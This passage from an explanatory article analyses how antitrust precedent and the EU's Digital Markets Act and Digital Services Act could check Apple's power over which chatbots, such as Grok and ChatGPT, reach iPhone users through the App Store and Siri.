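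Even consistent enforcement would not excuse every restriction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected safety as an excuse for suppressing competition itself. Apple's position in the Epic case was stronger because it argued that App Review helps the iPhone compete.

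In the dispute over the ChatGPT deal, Apple could cite safety to justify testing each chatbot before adding it to Siri, but could hardly use it to justify promising OpenAI to exclude every other chatbot, however safe. Apple says it made no such promise, in which case it would not need a safety defence for one.

The senators wanted Apple to use its control over the App Store more forcefully, and Musk's companies wanted a court to limit that control. These demands are compatible if Apple removes apps under published rules that it applies to everyone, including its partners. They conflict over how much discretion Apple should have, because broad discretion allows it to act against new kinds of abuse but also to hide favouritism.

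### Who else could check Apple's power?

US authorities can currently do little about Apple's treatment of chatbots. The Texas court can no longer order Apple to change Siri, and the Justice Department's case in New Jersey concerns smartphone restrictions more broadly. Individual senators can ask questions and attract publicity. In April, the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) described students who were afraid to come to school, but a letter cannot force Apple to change its rules.

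The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is closer to the subject of the suit. It lists ten kinds of service that the European Commission can regulate, including app stores, operating systems and virtual assistants. Once the Commission designates a particular service, that service has to follow the law's rules on fair treatment of other businesses. The Commission has designated iOS and the App Store but, as Constantin reported, no virtual assistant.

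A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and its owner is large enough. The Commission can also designate a smaller service after an investigation if businesses depend on it to reach customers. It did this with iPadOS, Apple's tablet software, and the broadcasters asked it to do the same with Siri.

In its April review of the DMA, the Commission declined to add AI as a new category. A chatbot therefore comes under the DMA only if it fits an existing category, such as virtual assistants or search engines. This leaves less of a gap in coverage for Siri, which is clearly a virtual assistant, than for chatbots that combine some functions of a virtual assistant and a search engine.

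If Siri were designated under the DMA, Apple would have to let other companies' services connect to it on the same terms as its own, but could still take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the phone's integrity. Grok would therefore not automatically get a place in Siri. Apple would have to justify those steps, so the argument over safety would continue in Europe, with more of the burden on Apple. Protecting a phone from tampering is also a narrower aim than preventing sexual deepfakes.

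The Commission may be able to help other chatbots without designating Siri. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. It relied on Android's designation as an operating system, and iOS has the same designation.

The existing rules for the App Store cover complaints much like those of Musk's companies. Apple must apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to rankings and to developers' access to the store, and must offer European developers a way to settle disputes. If Apple delayed Grok's updates in Europe to help OpenAI, xAI could complain to the Commission without proving that Apple has a monopoly in smartphones.

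But the DMA also weakens the power Apple used in January. It requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, and Apple checks the apps in those stores mainly for security and fraud. One of the stores began offering a pornography app in February 2025. Apple said it was deeply concerned about the risks to users, especially children, and blamed the law for forcing it to allow the app. If Apple had removed Grok from the App Store in January, xAI could have offered it to iPhone users in the EU through another store.

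A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals with harmful content. The Commission has classed both X and the App Store as very large platforms, which must assess and reduce serious risks to the public, including gender-based violence and harm to children. It can fine a company that fails to do so up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission could use this law to ask Apple why it kept offering Grok, and the DMA to examine whether Apple treated Grok fairly.
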